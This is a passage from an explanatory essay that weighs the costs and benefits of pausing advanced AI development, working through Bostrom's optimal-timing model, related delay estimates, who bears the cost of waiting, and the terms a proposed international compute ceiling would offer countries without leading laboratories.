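All these inputs are invented, but the answer depends on them so heavily that no general claim about delay can be right without specifying them. The least certain input is *p*. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but *p* is the amount by which delay reduces that chance. If ten years of delay reduced it from 10% to 5%, the delay would be worthwhile even if AI could prevent half of all deaths. A reduction to only 9.9% would not justify the delay even in the first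 example.

### Richer lives and longer lives

The simple calculation treats every dollar of benefit as equally valuable, but an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. The economist Charles Jones built this into a 2024 model in which society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, and society should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

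An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer but might kill everyone first, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. In the table's three formulas, *c* is income as a multiple of today's. All three give a year of life the same value at today's income, but in each successive row the value of extra income falls faster as income rises. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to its value with AI.

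| Value of a year of life | Highest acceptable risk if AI makes people ten times richer | The same, if they also live twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | 28% | 64% |
| 7 − 1/*c* | 13% | 57% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 8% | 54% |

If AI only brings wealth, people should accept a risk of between 8% and 28%, depending on a formula whose inputs economists can't measure very well. If it also doubles their lifespans, they should accept a risk of more than 50% in every case, because a second lifetime stays valuable however rich they are. The case against delay is much stronger if advanced AI would cure ageing than if it would mainly produce cheaper software.

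Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would greatly improve health. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that it would raise this to 1,400. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

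He then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *P* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m* the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *n* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*P*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die of other causes in the meantime. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

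| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 1% a year | None | None |
| Risk falls 10% a year | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Risk falls 10% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, but life after AI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |

Most of these delays are much shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind, although the model can also produce delays that long. With a 50% starting risk that falls by only 1% a year and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 29 years.

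The choice to count only living people matters even more. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching against other threats to humanity as a whole. On that view, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety research improves its chances by more than a year of other dangers reduces them. Ordinary deaths are not a reason to hurry, because humanity survives them. If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, as in Bostrom's example, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch is then about 1% instead of 19%.

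Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Another critic, in a forum discussion of the paper, expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though its calculation leaves out most moral and practical problems. A reply defended the paper as one part of a fuller moral view. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion from the model.

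He does think the best time to pause is after developers have built a very capable system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, which Fortune says followed a government finding about its capabilities, was a small delay of roughly this kind. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once such a model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it.

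A pause can also increase the risk, which makes *p* negative. Bostrom's examples include research moving to less careful countries or to the military, and chips and algorithms improving in the meantime so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. MIRI's proposed bans on chip and algorithm research partly address the last problem, but are also among its most burdensome provisions.

### Who would bear the delay

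Bostrom argues that the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting, because they may die before the benefits arrive. Poorer people also tend to have fewer years left and have more to gain from a large improvement in living standards. Young, healthy people in rich countries have much less to lose from waiting, and are probably more likely to have a say in the decision.

Each year of delay in AI might delay new treatments by less than a year. New drugs still need clinical trials, and if trials or hospitals are the bottleneck, faster discovery mostly leaves more drugs waiting. Researchers could also keep using existing models to develop drugs. Patients would lose the most if medical progress depends on general-purpose systems far more capable than today's, and nobody knows whether it does.

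The ceiling might hurt the leading laboratories less than expected, because they could keep selling models already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while no newcomer could lawfully train a rival of that size. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would still lose a great deal, and so would Nvidia, which could not design better AI chips and might face a cap on production. If the US government took over privately owned chips, it would have to compensate the owners, so taxpayers would bear some of the cost.

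If the danger is real, future people have the most at stake but cannot vote on what is done about it. A catastrophe would prevent them from ever living, while a permanent pause would deprive them of the same benefits that living patients were waiting for. Bostrom considers a permanent pause a serious possibility under a strict worldwide ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

### Terms for countries without leading laboratories

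A ceiling fails if a country with enough chips does not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but the limits were not enforced elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Some countries without leading laboratories, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands, also control the supply of chips.

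The draft's main inducement to join is access to chips. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. If Malaysia joined, a university in Kuala Lumpur would get more favorable treatment than the case-by-case review it faces now, though its 64 chips would have to go to a monitored site. Outsiders would also face more pressure than they do from an American export control, because with China in the agreement they could not buy from Huawei instead.

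Countries such as India and Brazil would still have to admit inspectors, outlaw some research and abandon any plan to build a leading model, while American and Chinese companies kept theirs. Every member would have a representative in the division that classifies research, but only the United States and China would start with a veto. Under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, most countries similarly gave up the weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. That treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea left. If MIRI is right about the danger, its agreement could not survive even one such failure.

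Better terms might include a guaranteed amount of computing power for medicine and agriculture, or a vote on exemptions. The draft includes neither, although it allows the council to admit more members. In the first example above, a delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would be worth $80 trillion to the world and cost $10 trillion. The $80 trillion is the value of lives that might be saved, so governments could not use it to compensate the countries that lose. The compensation would have to come from the budgets of countries that were also giving up some of the benefits of AI.
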